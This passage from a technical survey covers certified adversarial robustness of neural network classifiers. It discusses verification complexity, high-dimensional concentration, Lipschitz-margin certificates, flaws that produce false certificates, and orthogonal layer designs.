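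Gourdeau and colleagues note that no general method can check an arbitrary function at every point of a ball, even if every coordinate must be a fraction. A search through these points would eventually find an error if one existed, but otherwise it might never end.

Ordinary neural networks have more structure than arbitrary functions. Most use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each ReLU is in one of two states, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. We can then use a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, to check whether any point in an ℓ∞ ball produces those states and gives another class the higher score. This reduces the infinitely many points in the ball to a finite number of cases, one for each combination of states. But a network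 with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and image classifiers have many thousands of ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that complete verification of ReLU networks, which must always either prove the property or find a counterexample, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found and repaired flaws in the original proofs, but the result itself stands. To show that the problem is in NP, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) guesses the state of each ReLU and solves the linear program that remains. Guessing a counterexample directly would also require showing that some counterexample can be written in few digits.

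Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample, a single input that can be confirmed by running the network once. A proof that no counterexample exists has to cover every case and may be exponentially long, so some papers describe verification as coNP-hard instead.

Restricting the network's shape does not help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, it is hard to verify that the output never exceeds a threshold in a given region. With two classes, checking stability in a ball is a problem of this form, where the output is the difference between the two scores, so this weaker demand is also hard to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete for networks only four units wide, provided they may be deep. Verifying networks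 that round their numbers to a few bits, as many deployed ones do, can be PSPACE-hard, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023). Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

These worst-case results mean that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide the question for every network and every ball. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and they do not apply to a procedure that may return "unknown". In a small ball, many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout, which leaves the verifier fewer combinations to check. For example, a ReLU whose input varies only between 0.2 and 0.9 is always active. If only 20 of 10,000 ReLUs can change state, at most about a million combinations remain.

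Modern verifiers combine this idea with approximate bounds. Let the gap between the winning score and its rival be

g(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Each ReLU can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately can prove only that g is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out a change in the prediction. But the two ReLUs cannot both be 1 at the same input. If the verifier splits the problem at zero, one ReLU is zero in each half and g is at least 0.5 in both, so the prediction is stable. Verifiers repeat such splits until every piece is settled or time runs out, and the number of pieces can double with each split.

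Reluplex postponed splitting for as long as it could by leaving the inputs and outputs of some ReLUs temporarily mismatched and correcting them later. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports that in many cases no split was needed. Reluplex could verify properties of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, with networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could handle. These networks were still small, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters.

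Tools have since improved much. Seven completed the 2025 competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues, which had 25 benchmarks and a time limit for every query. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. Some image networks in the main track had up to 7.4 million parameters, and an additional track included VGG-16, which has 138 million. The VGG-16 queries ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values, so network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

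The competition's vision transformers, a type of image network now in wide use, show the limits better. The benchmark's designers shrank them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are so difficult to verify. These networks classified only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifiers had 100 seconds per image to prove or disprove robustness within a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius. The designers had already removed most images that an attack could break or a simple bound could certify, so the remaining queries were deliberately hard. Even so, the networks were far smaller than those ordinarily used.

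Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification cannot run in real time on networks of interesting size because the problem is NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not establish this, since typical cases could be easy, but the network sizes and time limits in the competition support their conclusion.

The property these tools prove about image classifiers is nearly always stability. In the competition's format, a counterexample to robustness is any point in the allowed region where another class scores highest. No query checks what the altered image actually shows.

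A designer who wants only stability can avoid much of the computation. Proving stability is hard for arbitrary ReLU networks, but that doesn't rule out building networks for which a quick check can prove it. Such a check will miss some predictions that are in fact stable.

### A few errors close to almost everything

Even if correctness around every input were easy to define and check, a classifier with a very low error rate could still have an error near almost every input, because of how volume behaves in high dimensions.

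The isoperimetric inequality began as the result that, of all plane figures with the same area, the circle has the shortest boundary. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the version for spheres. This version compares sets that cover the same share of a sphere's surface by how much each one grows when every point within distance ε of it is added. No set grows less than a cap, the piece of the surface that a flat cut slices off.

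In high dimensions, even caps grow fast. The squares of a point's coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, so with 500 coordinates, each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Almost the entire surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. A hemisphere covers half the surface, and adding the points within 0.1 of it raises the share to about 98.7%. By the isoperimetric inequality, the same expansion raises the share of any other set that covers half the surface to at least as much.

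The same fact can be stated for functions. Let f be a function on this sphere with Lipschitz constant 1, and let m be its median, so that f is at most m on at least half of the surface. About 98.7% of all points lie within 0.1 of that half, and f cannot rise by more than 0.1 over that distance, so f is at most m + 0.1 at those points. The same argument from the other side shows that f is at least m − 0.1 on about 98.7% of points. So f is within 0.1 of m on at least 97.5% of the sphere, although its Lipschitz constant would allow it to vary by as much as 2 between opposite poles. Isoperimetry is the property that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of the probability mass, and many high-dimensional distributions besides the sphere have it.

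The distance from an input to the nearest error is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, since moving the input changes that distance by at most the length of the move. Isoperimetry therefore makes the distance almost the same for most inputs. The distance is zero wherever the classifier errs, so unless errors are extraordinarily rare, its value for most inputs must be small.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on a problem where the correct answers are known, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions, drawn at random from one of two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere it came from. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

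They then searched for errors with an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so the true label could not change and every point visited was one that the data could have produced. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the true label stays the same, each misclassified point counts as a failure under both the exact definition and the constant one.

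The paper also proves a limit that holds for every classifier. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ of a bell curve in the upper tail. The proof starts from the worst case for an attacker, in which all the errors sit together in one cap. For an error rate of 0.1%, the tail begins at 3.09 standard deviations. One standard deviation of a coordinate is 1/√500 = 0.0447, so the cap begins at a height of 3.09 × 0.0447 ≈ 0.14. A typical point is near the equator, at height zero, and needs to move only about 0.14 to reach it. If the errors are spread out in any other way, they are on average no farther off.

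Improving accuracy increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. By the same formula, doubling the distance to 0.28 would require an error rate of about one in three billion. The team trained 60 networks, using three designs and training sets of five sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. A network with 29 million parameters did about as well as one with a single hidden layer. On this data, then, the distance to the nearest error reflected the networks' error rates rather than an avoidable flaw in where their errors fell.

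Under the bound, a model can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors. One of the three designs squares its internal values instead of using ReLUs, which suits a problem about length. With unlimited training data, it learned a boundary that separates the spheres perfectly. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that determine its boundary were outside the correct range, and it still had adversarial examples.

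Strings of bits behave similarly. Diochnos and colleagues, using the exact definition, studied a classifier that errs on 1% of uniformly random strings of n bits. As Gourdeau and colleagues report, an attacker can raise that error to one half by flipping on the order of √n bits. The counterpart of a cap here is the set of strings with unusually many 1s. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 1% have at least 5,117 ones. If the classifier errs on exactly those strings, an attacker can start from any string with at least 5,000 ones, which is half of them, and reach an error with at most 117 flips, a little over 1% of the bits. If the same number of errors were arranged differently, 117 flips would reach an error from at least as many strings.

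Isoperimetry also limits stability, sometimes more severely. Suppose a classifier gives one label to half of a single sphere in 500 dimensions and another label to the rest. By the expansion of half-sized sets, at least 97.5% of points lie within 0.1 of a point with the other label. The classifier may be correct everywhere, with an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero, but almost none of its predictions are stable at that radius. The concentric spheres avoid this problem because the two classes are 0.3 apart. A classifier that cuts at a length of 1.15 is always right on them, and no change smaller than 0.15 alters its answer. On concentrated data, exact correctness requires a vanishing error rate, and a classifier that is both stable and accurate also requires a gap between the classes.

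This applies to photographs only to the extent that their distribution is equally concentrated, and evidence from handwritten digits suggests that it is not. A sphere is the same in all directions, but images of digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors at the far end of the direction in which MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, varies most. The set contained 1% of the data, and the average distance from an image to the set was 6.59. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had a slightly lower error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. Concentration therefore does not force errors on MNIST to be that close, and in principle a classifier could err just as often with its errors five times farther away.

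The distance to the errors depends greatly on their direction. A second hypothetical set, placed along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, covered only 0.01% of the data but lay at an average distance of 0.084. It was a hundred times rarer than the first set and almost eighty times closer. This is consistent with the results of adversarial training, which has made networks more robust without making them more accurate on clean images. That would have been impossible on the spheres, where the networks were already near the limit.

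Both constructions concern one simple dataset, and they do not measure how concentrated the distribution of larger photographs is. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that real data may lie closer to a structured, lower-dimensional surface than to a uniform sphere, and considers the sphere bound unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The geometric argument is proven for concentrated distributions, but nobody has established how strongly it applies to real images.

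### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find

Finding a robust classifier may take too long even when one exists and a modest sample contains enough information to identify it. Gourdeau and colleagues credit Bubeck and co-authors, as well as Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, with showing that such problems exist if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

A small example uses a function from cryptography that takes a string of bits and a secret key and returns one bit. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell its outputs from coin flips. The key has 128 bits, and the true label of a string x is the function's output on x. Each input to the classifier is three copies of x followed by one bit that reveals the label. The attacker may flip any one bit of the input.

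Ordinary learning is trivial here because a classifier that reads the last bit is never wrong, but that classifier fails completely once the attacker flips that bit. A robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last bit, recovers x by taking a majority vote among the three copies, and applies the function with the right key. One flip cannot change the majority, so this classifier is correct and constant throughout every ball.

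Two hundred examples are almost certainly enough to identify the key. A wrong key matches each label with a probability of about one half, so the chance that any wrong key among the 2^128 possible keys fits all 200 is less than one in 10^21. A learner with unlimited time could therefore find the right key by trying them all. An efficient learner cannot learn a robust classifier, because doing so would break the cipher. Someone who wanted to predict the secret function could put known examples of it in the three-copies format, run the learner on them, and then query the resulting classifier with the last bit always set to 0. The attacker could have produced those same inputs, so a robust classifier must label them correctly, even without the key.

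Bubeck and co-authors also proved a hardness result without cryptography. It applies to learners that see only statistical averages over the data, not individual examples, a restriction that many standard algorithms satisfy. Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simpler proof that assumes only that some class of functions is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. If that class stays hard even when the learner can request the label of any string, so does the robust problem. Such requests made monotone conjunctions easy, so they help only when the underlying functions are simple enough.

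Switching to the constant-in-the-ball definition does not help in the three-copies problem, because the true label never changes within a ball and so the two definitions agree. A classifier that always answers 0 is stable, but being both stable and accurate is hard, and a small Lipschitz constant would not reveal the key.

This may matter little for photographs. The construction hides the robust signal behind a cipher, and there is no obvious reason why natural images would have that structure. People easily recognise slightly altered images, which suggests that the robust features of ordinary pictures are not cryptographically hidden, although it does not prove that a training algorithm can find them from a realistic number of examples.

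## How a Lipschitz bound becomes a guarantee

A quick proof that a prediction is stable needs only the margin at the input and an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the scores. Running the network once gives the margin. L depends only on the network's weights, so we only need to calculate it once for all inputs and radii. Combining them takes a few lines of algebra, but finding an L that is both valid and small is much harder.

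### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network gives class y the highest score at an input x, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. If the score function has Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm, the list of scores moves by a length of at most L‖δ‖. For another class j to overtake y, the score of y must fall by some amount a and the score of j must rise by some amount b, with a + b at least as large as the margin M. The squares of all the score changes add up to at most (L‖δ‖)², so a² + b² cannot exceed that either. Within this limit, a + b is greatest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2, which makes their sum √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change if

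‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the guarantee in this form. The √2 appears because the attacker's best strategy is to move two scores toward each other equally, which can close a gap of √2 L‖δ‖, whereas moving only one score can close a gap of L‖δ‖. Brau and colleagues give a general version for other norms. If the ℓ∞ norm is used for both inputs and scores, the factor is 2, because both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ at once.

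A common radius for certified CIFAR-10 networks is 36/255, or about 0.141, which is the length of a perturbation that changes a single pixel value by 36 brightness steps. With L = 1, the margin must exceed √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20, to certify this radius.

For the day-and-night classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Its scores, x and 1 − x, each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a change in x moves both, so the pair has a constant of √2. At x = 0.8, the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.6/(√2 × √2) = 0.3, which is the distance to the boundary at x = 0.5.

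The formula can also give a radius that is far too small. With the scores 3x + 1 and 3x, the first is always larger, yet L is 3√2 and the margin is 1, so the certified radius is only 1/6. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly avoids this problem, because the difference is always 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this for networks whose last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of features. If w_y and w_j are the weights for the two classes and L_sub bounds the earlier layers, the difference between the scores changes by at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ per unit of distance.

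A network's certified robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes this figure as a lower bound on the network's accuracy under the best possible attack. Accuracy under any attack that someone has actually run gives an upper bound.

### Only the ratio counts

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. One is a ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer image classifier, whose margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the certificate formula, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. The other has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of about 0.34. Its margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but its prediction is safe over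 more than three times the distance.

A small Lipschitz constant is just as uninformative by itself, since anyone can obtain one by scaling the scores down. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Price of Robustness* against theories that judge a classifier only by the Lipschitz constant of its score function. Scaling doesn't change the certificate, because the margin shrinks by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant. Chiron and colleagues show this for temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Von Berg and colleagues also divide the margin by the Lipschitz constant in their own theory.

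Scale does matter during training, because the usual loss depends on the size of the scores. Chiron and colleagues trained networks under various fixed limits and found that confidence matched accuracy best at L ≈ 32. When they trained a network with L = 1 and multiplied its scores afterwards, the best factor was only about 1.85. The L = 1 network was much less accurate than the L ≈ 32 network and was not a scaled-down copy of it.

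### When the certificate is exact

Under mild conditions, every two-class classifier has a score function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, however fragile the classifier is. Von Berg and colleagues use the signed distance function, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input changes this value by at most the length of the move. If the classifier is fragile, the value is close to zero at typical inputs.

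With a single signed score F instead of two separate scores, the certified radius is |F|/L, without the factor of √2. If F is the signed distance to the boundary, the radius equals the distance to the boundary, which is the most any method could certify. For the concentric spheres of the previous section, the score ‖x‖ − 1.15 is a signed distance, so it certifies the full distance of 0.15 on the inner sphere.

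Other 1-Lipschitz scores certify less than the true distance to the boundary when their slope drops below 1 between the boundary and the input. For example, if a score climbs with slope 1 for the first 0.5 from the boundary and slope 0.2 after that, it reaches only 0.6 at a distance of 1, so the certificate covers 0.6 of the true distance.

The signed distance function exists, but it can be hard to compute. For an arbitrary ReLU network, we could use the exact distance to determine whether a prediction is stable in any given ball, and that problem is NP-hard. Signed-distance classifiers are designed to avoid this difficulty. Brau and colleagues explain that if a smooth score has a slope of exactly 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, it must equal the signed distance near the boundary. Designers therefore build networks with a slope of 1.

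### Global and local bounds

So far L has been a global constant, valid for every pair of inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko, who objected that one sharp transition anywhere can inflate it, proved a guarantee that uses only the slopes near x. Let M_j be the gap between the winning score and the score of class j, and let L_j(R) be the steepest slope of that gap within distance R of x. The prediction cannot change within

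the largest value, over all R > 0, of min { R, the smallest M_j / L_j(R) over the rival classes j }.

The proof follows the straight line from x to the altered input. The gap shrinks by at most L_j(R) per unit of length along this line, so an attacker who stays within distance R must move the input at least M_j / L_j(R) to close it. The slopes beyond distance R are unknown, so the guarantee cannot exceed R.

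For example, suppose the margin is 0.3, there is a single rival class, and the gap has a slope of at most 1 within 0.5 of x but up to 8 elsewhere. The global constant certifies a radius of 0.3/8, or about 0.04, while the local bound with R = 0.5 certifies 0.3. However, the local bound must be computed separately for every input. Hein and Andriushchenko worked it out only for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with each further layer.

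Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the factor by which each simplification shrinks the certified radius in practice. They compared a small image network trained in the ordinary way with one they trained to have large margins relative to its Lipschitz bound. The factors are listed below.

| Simplification | Ordinary network | Network trained for certification |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants instead of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
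| Global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of the nearest adversarial example found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Tsuzuku and colleagues could not compute the true constants, so they estimated them from the steepest slopes they could find, and the division between the rows is approximate. Even so, in the ordinary network, switching from local to global constants loosened the bound only a little, and nearly all the looseness came from multiplying layer constants. This weakens Hein and Andriushchenko's case against global constants, because the global bounds they compared with their local ones were themselves loose.

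Training removed most of the slack. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 in the ordinary network to 1.02 in the second network. Attacks on the ordinary network typically succeeded at a distance of 0.97, slightly less than the second network's median certified radius.

### Bounding the constant of a given network

Szegedy and colleagues' rule of multiplying layer constants extends to networks with branches. Tsuzuku and colleagues list the other rules needed. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, their constants add, and if it places the outputs side by side, the combined constant is √(L₁² + L₂²). These bounds are trivial to compute but can be enormous. Many image networks contain blocks that add their input back to their output. The unchanged input has constant 1, so if the inner layers also have constant 1, the block gets a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. Twenty-seven such blocks in a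 row get a bound of 2^27, or about 134 million.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of even a network with two ReLUs. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2. The last layer adds two numbers, which can also stretch lengths by √2, so the product is 2. The network could reach that value only if both ReLUs responded to the same small change in x, but one of them is always off.

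Scaman and Virmaux measured how much the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the constant of the whole network. They used networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid of points closely estimates the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid gave 17.1. Their own method, which bounds each pair of neighbouring layers together, lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463. For a version of AlexNet, it gave about 5.5 million, compared with a product of 36 million, and both are too large to be useful for a certificate.

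Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) surveys and extends results showing that the constant is also hard to approximate. With three layers, approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, every efficient method for computing upper bounds must therefore overshoot by more than any given factor, even a million, on some networks.

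Froese and colleagues also asked whether having few inputs makes the problem easier. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so the obvious exact method is to check the slope in every region and take the steepest. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer, there can be about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is 10^20. Froese and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some special designs are easier. For example, if a network's output is a convex function of its input, its Lipschitz constant under the ℓ1 norm can be computed in polynomial time.

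Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, offers tighter upper bounds at a higher price. It makes use of what we know about each ReLU. When a ReLU's input changes by d, its output changes by some amount a in the same direction and no farther, so a(d − a) ≥ 0. In the network for |x|, the second ReLU receives −x, so its change b satisfies b(−d − b) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by a + b, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

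d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This proves a bound of 1, which is the true constant. A semidefinite program automates the search for such identities. It looks for nonnegative multipliers, one per neuron (here both are 2), that prove the smallest possible L.

The standard version of this method is LipSDP. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) say its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons makes the calculation take about eight times as long. They use one multiplier per neuron because a more general form of the method turned out to have counterexamples. Solving a separate problem for each layer takes much less computation, but they show that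 each problem then returns the square of that layer's largest singular value, so the result is the product bound again.

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani avoid that loss by breaking the large program into an equivalent series of small ones and solving them in order, so computation time grows only in proportion to depth. Their method can also bound the network's slope only within a region around an input. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the actual slope there while remaining a strict upper bound. This brings Hein and Andriushchenko's local approach to deeper networks, though each new region again needs its own calculation.

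### False certificates

The certificate divides by L, so overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but underestimating it makes the guarantee false. Power iteration, the usual way to find a layer's largest singular value, gives an underestimate. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the weight matrix and its transpose, and records how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix can't stretch any vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches that value from below. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 and a starting vector midway between the two corresponding directions, the first three estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998.

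Tsuzuku and colleagues dealt with this by adding an error term and taking the largest of 128 parallel runs, which leaves a chance of failure below one in 10^12. A more recent method, Gram iteration, is deterministic. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the multiplications. The result is never less than the largest singular value. For the same matrix, successive estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001, which approach the true value from above.

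Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that such errors were exploitable. They examined the published code for GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson for training networks with certificates. The code added a billionth to a vector's length during power iteration to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, this addition was larger than the length and made the estimate of L far too low.

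Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary, fragile digit classifier. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then computed a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images in the 10,000-image test set. Someone could publish such a network online with a high certified accuracy that guarantees nothing about its robustness.

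They found two other flaws in the code. If all the scores for an input were equal, the code certified that input at every radius, even though it lies on the decision boundary. For networks with extremely small weights, rounding reduced the computed L to zero, so the code certified every input at every radius.

They responded with a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. Stability, unlike the correct label of a photograph, can be specified in a few lines: for every input within the stated distance, the same class has the highest score. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. The program computes with exact fractions, uses Gram iteration, and adds back a bound on the error from truncating long decimals.

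On a network for handwritten digits, the verified program gave a certified robust accuracy of 95.40% at a radius of 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 57.7%, it gave 35.95% at a radius of 0.141. The GloRo code's figures for these networks were at most 0.22 percentage points higher, so its estimates were nearly right for networks trained in good faith. Certifying one output took about 8 milliseconds, but computing L for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. The program certified 95.74% of the digit network's predictions as stable, whether correct or not, and attacks showed that at most 97.46% were, which leaves a range of only 1.72 percentage points for the true figure.

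The Dafny proof still describes a network that computes with real numbers, but actual networks round every result. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network run this way is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He searched for false certificates from the verified program and found them for all three of its original networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, his search found no counterexample to the certificate of any test image.

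An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every value leaving the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the next layer to cancel it. In real-number arithmetic the cancellation is almost perfect, and L does not change. But the usual 32-bit format keeps only about seven digits, so 1,000,000.123 becomes 1,000,000.125, and errors of that size remain after the next layer cancels the million. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. With similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

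Increasing L cannot fix this because no constant covers a jump between neighbouring inputs. Murray keeps the real-number L and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. To be certified, a prediction then needs enough extra margin to cover that movement. The new check rejected every certificate that he had refuted, and it reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. He proved the theory in Rocq, a proof checker, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

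## Building and training networks with a known Lipschitz constant

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an easily computed but far too loose bound on the network's constant, and tighter bounds take too long to compute for big networks. Designers therefore build networks for which the product is already a tight bound. They usually give every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product is at most 1 at any depth. To get a different constant L, they multiply the final scores by L, which leaves every certified radius unchanged.

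### Why orthogonal matrices make the bound tight

The product bound can be loose even when every layer has a constant of 1. Suppose one layer takes two numbers, keeps the first and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and keeps the second. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the product bound is 1. Together, though, they shrink every input to a tenth of its length, so the true constant is 0.1, and a certificate that uses 1 covers only a tenth of the radius it could.

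An orthogonal matrix W preserves length, meaning ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. In two dimensions, the orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections. The product bound is usually loose because the directions one layer stretches most don't line up with those the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they stretch every direction equally. Their product is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear parts of the network.

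Spectral normalization, which takes less computation, divides each matrix by its largest singular value. This keeps the constant at 1 but lets the other singular values shrink, as in the example above. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that if a network with a single output has layers of norm at most 1 and a slope of 1 almost everywhere, one can replace every weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes. The stricter requirement therefore excludes no functions in this case, which is important because a slope of 1 makes a certificate match the true distance to the boundary.

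A layer whose matrix has fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions, so it preserves length only for inputs in the directions it keeps. It still never increases an input's length.

### Three ways to keep the weights orthogonal

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, so a single step can make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Designers have corrected for this in the loss, the network or the optimizer.

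Cisse and colleagues put it in the loss in 2017, in what they called Parseval networks. They added a penalty for each weight matrix,

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Brau and colleagues point out that, with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty is the same as a classical algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step turns a singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999.

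Training on the classification loss keeps moving the weight matrices away from orthogonality, and running the correction to convergence after every update would take too much computation. Parseval networks are therefore trained with only a few correction steps per update. This leaves their matrices only approximately orthogonal, so a valid certificate needs a separate upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant. Anil and colleagues ran the same kind of iteration inside the network, two or three times per pass during training and at least 15 times at the end.

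Other designers let training adjust a free matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the exponential of A = θ − θᵀ, defined by the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Let θ have rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.5). Subtracting its transpose gives A, with rows (0, −0.6) and (0.6, 0). A² is −0.36 times the identity, so in the power series for exp(A), the even powers contribute only to the diagonal, where they sum to 1 − 0.6²/2 + 0.6⁴/24 − … = cos 0.6 ≈ 0.825. The odd powers contribute only off the diagonal, where they sum to −sin 0.6 ≈ −0.565 in the upper right and sin 0.6 ≈ 0.565 in the lower left. So exp(A) has rows (0.825, −0.565) and (0.565, 0.825), which is a rotation by 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. Any other θ also gives a rotation, so training can change θ freely.

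A computer has to stop the series somewhere. If it stops after A²/2, the rows are (0.82, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.82), and this matrix stretches every vector by 1.6%. Twenty such layers would stretch a perturbation by 38%, and certificates that assumed a constant of 1 would be false. Skew orthogonal convolutions, a 2021 design by Singla and Feizi, use a truncated series. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that earlier work found these layers can exceed a constant of 1. They also tested LOT, a design that computes a matrix square root by repeated approximation, and found that from a common random starting point it was still not orthogonal after 50 iterations.

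The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, avoids the series. For the same A it gives rows (0.471, 0.882) and (−0.882, 0.471), another exact rotation, but it requires inverting a matrix as large as W. Lai and colleagues reduced this cost with block reflectors. Their free parameter V is a tall matrix with fewer columns than rows, and the weights are

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

A block reflector W, built from a matrix V, reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is a reflection. Computing W requires inverting a matrix with only as many rows as V has columns, typically between an eighth and a half of the layer's width. One such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but in experiments a stack of them did about as well as layers without that restriction.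 On a ten-layer test network, LOT took almost five times as long to train as block reflectors. Skew orthogonal convolutions trained slightly faster than block reflectors but took nearly eight times as long to classify images.

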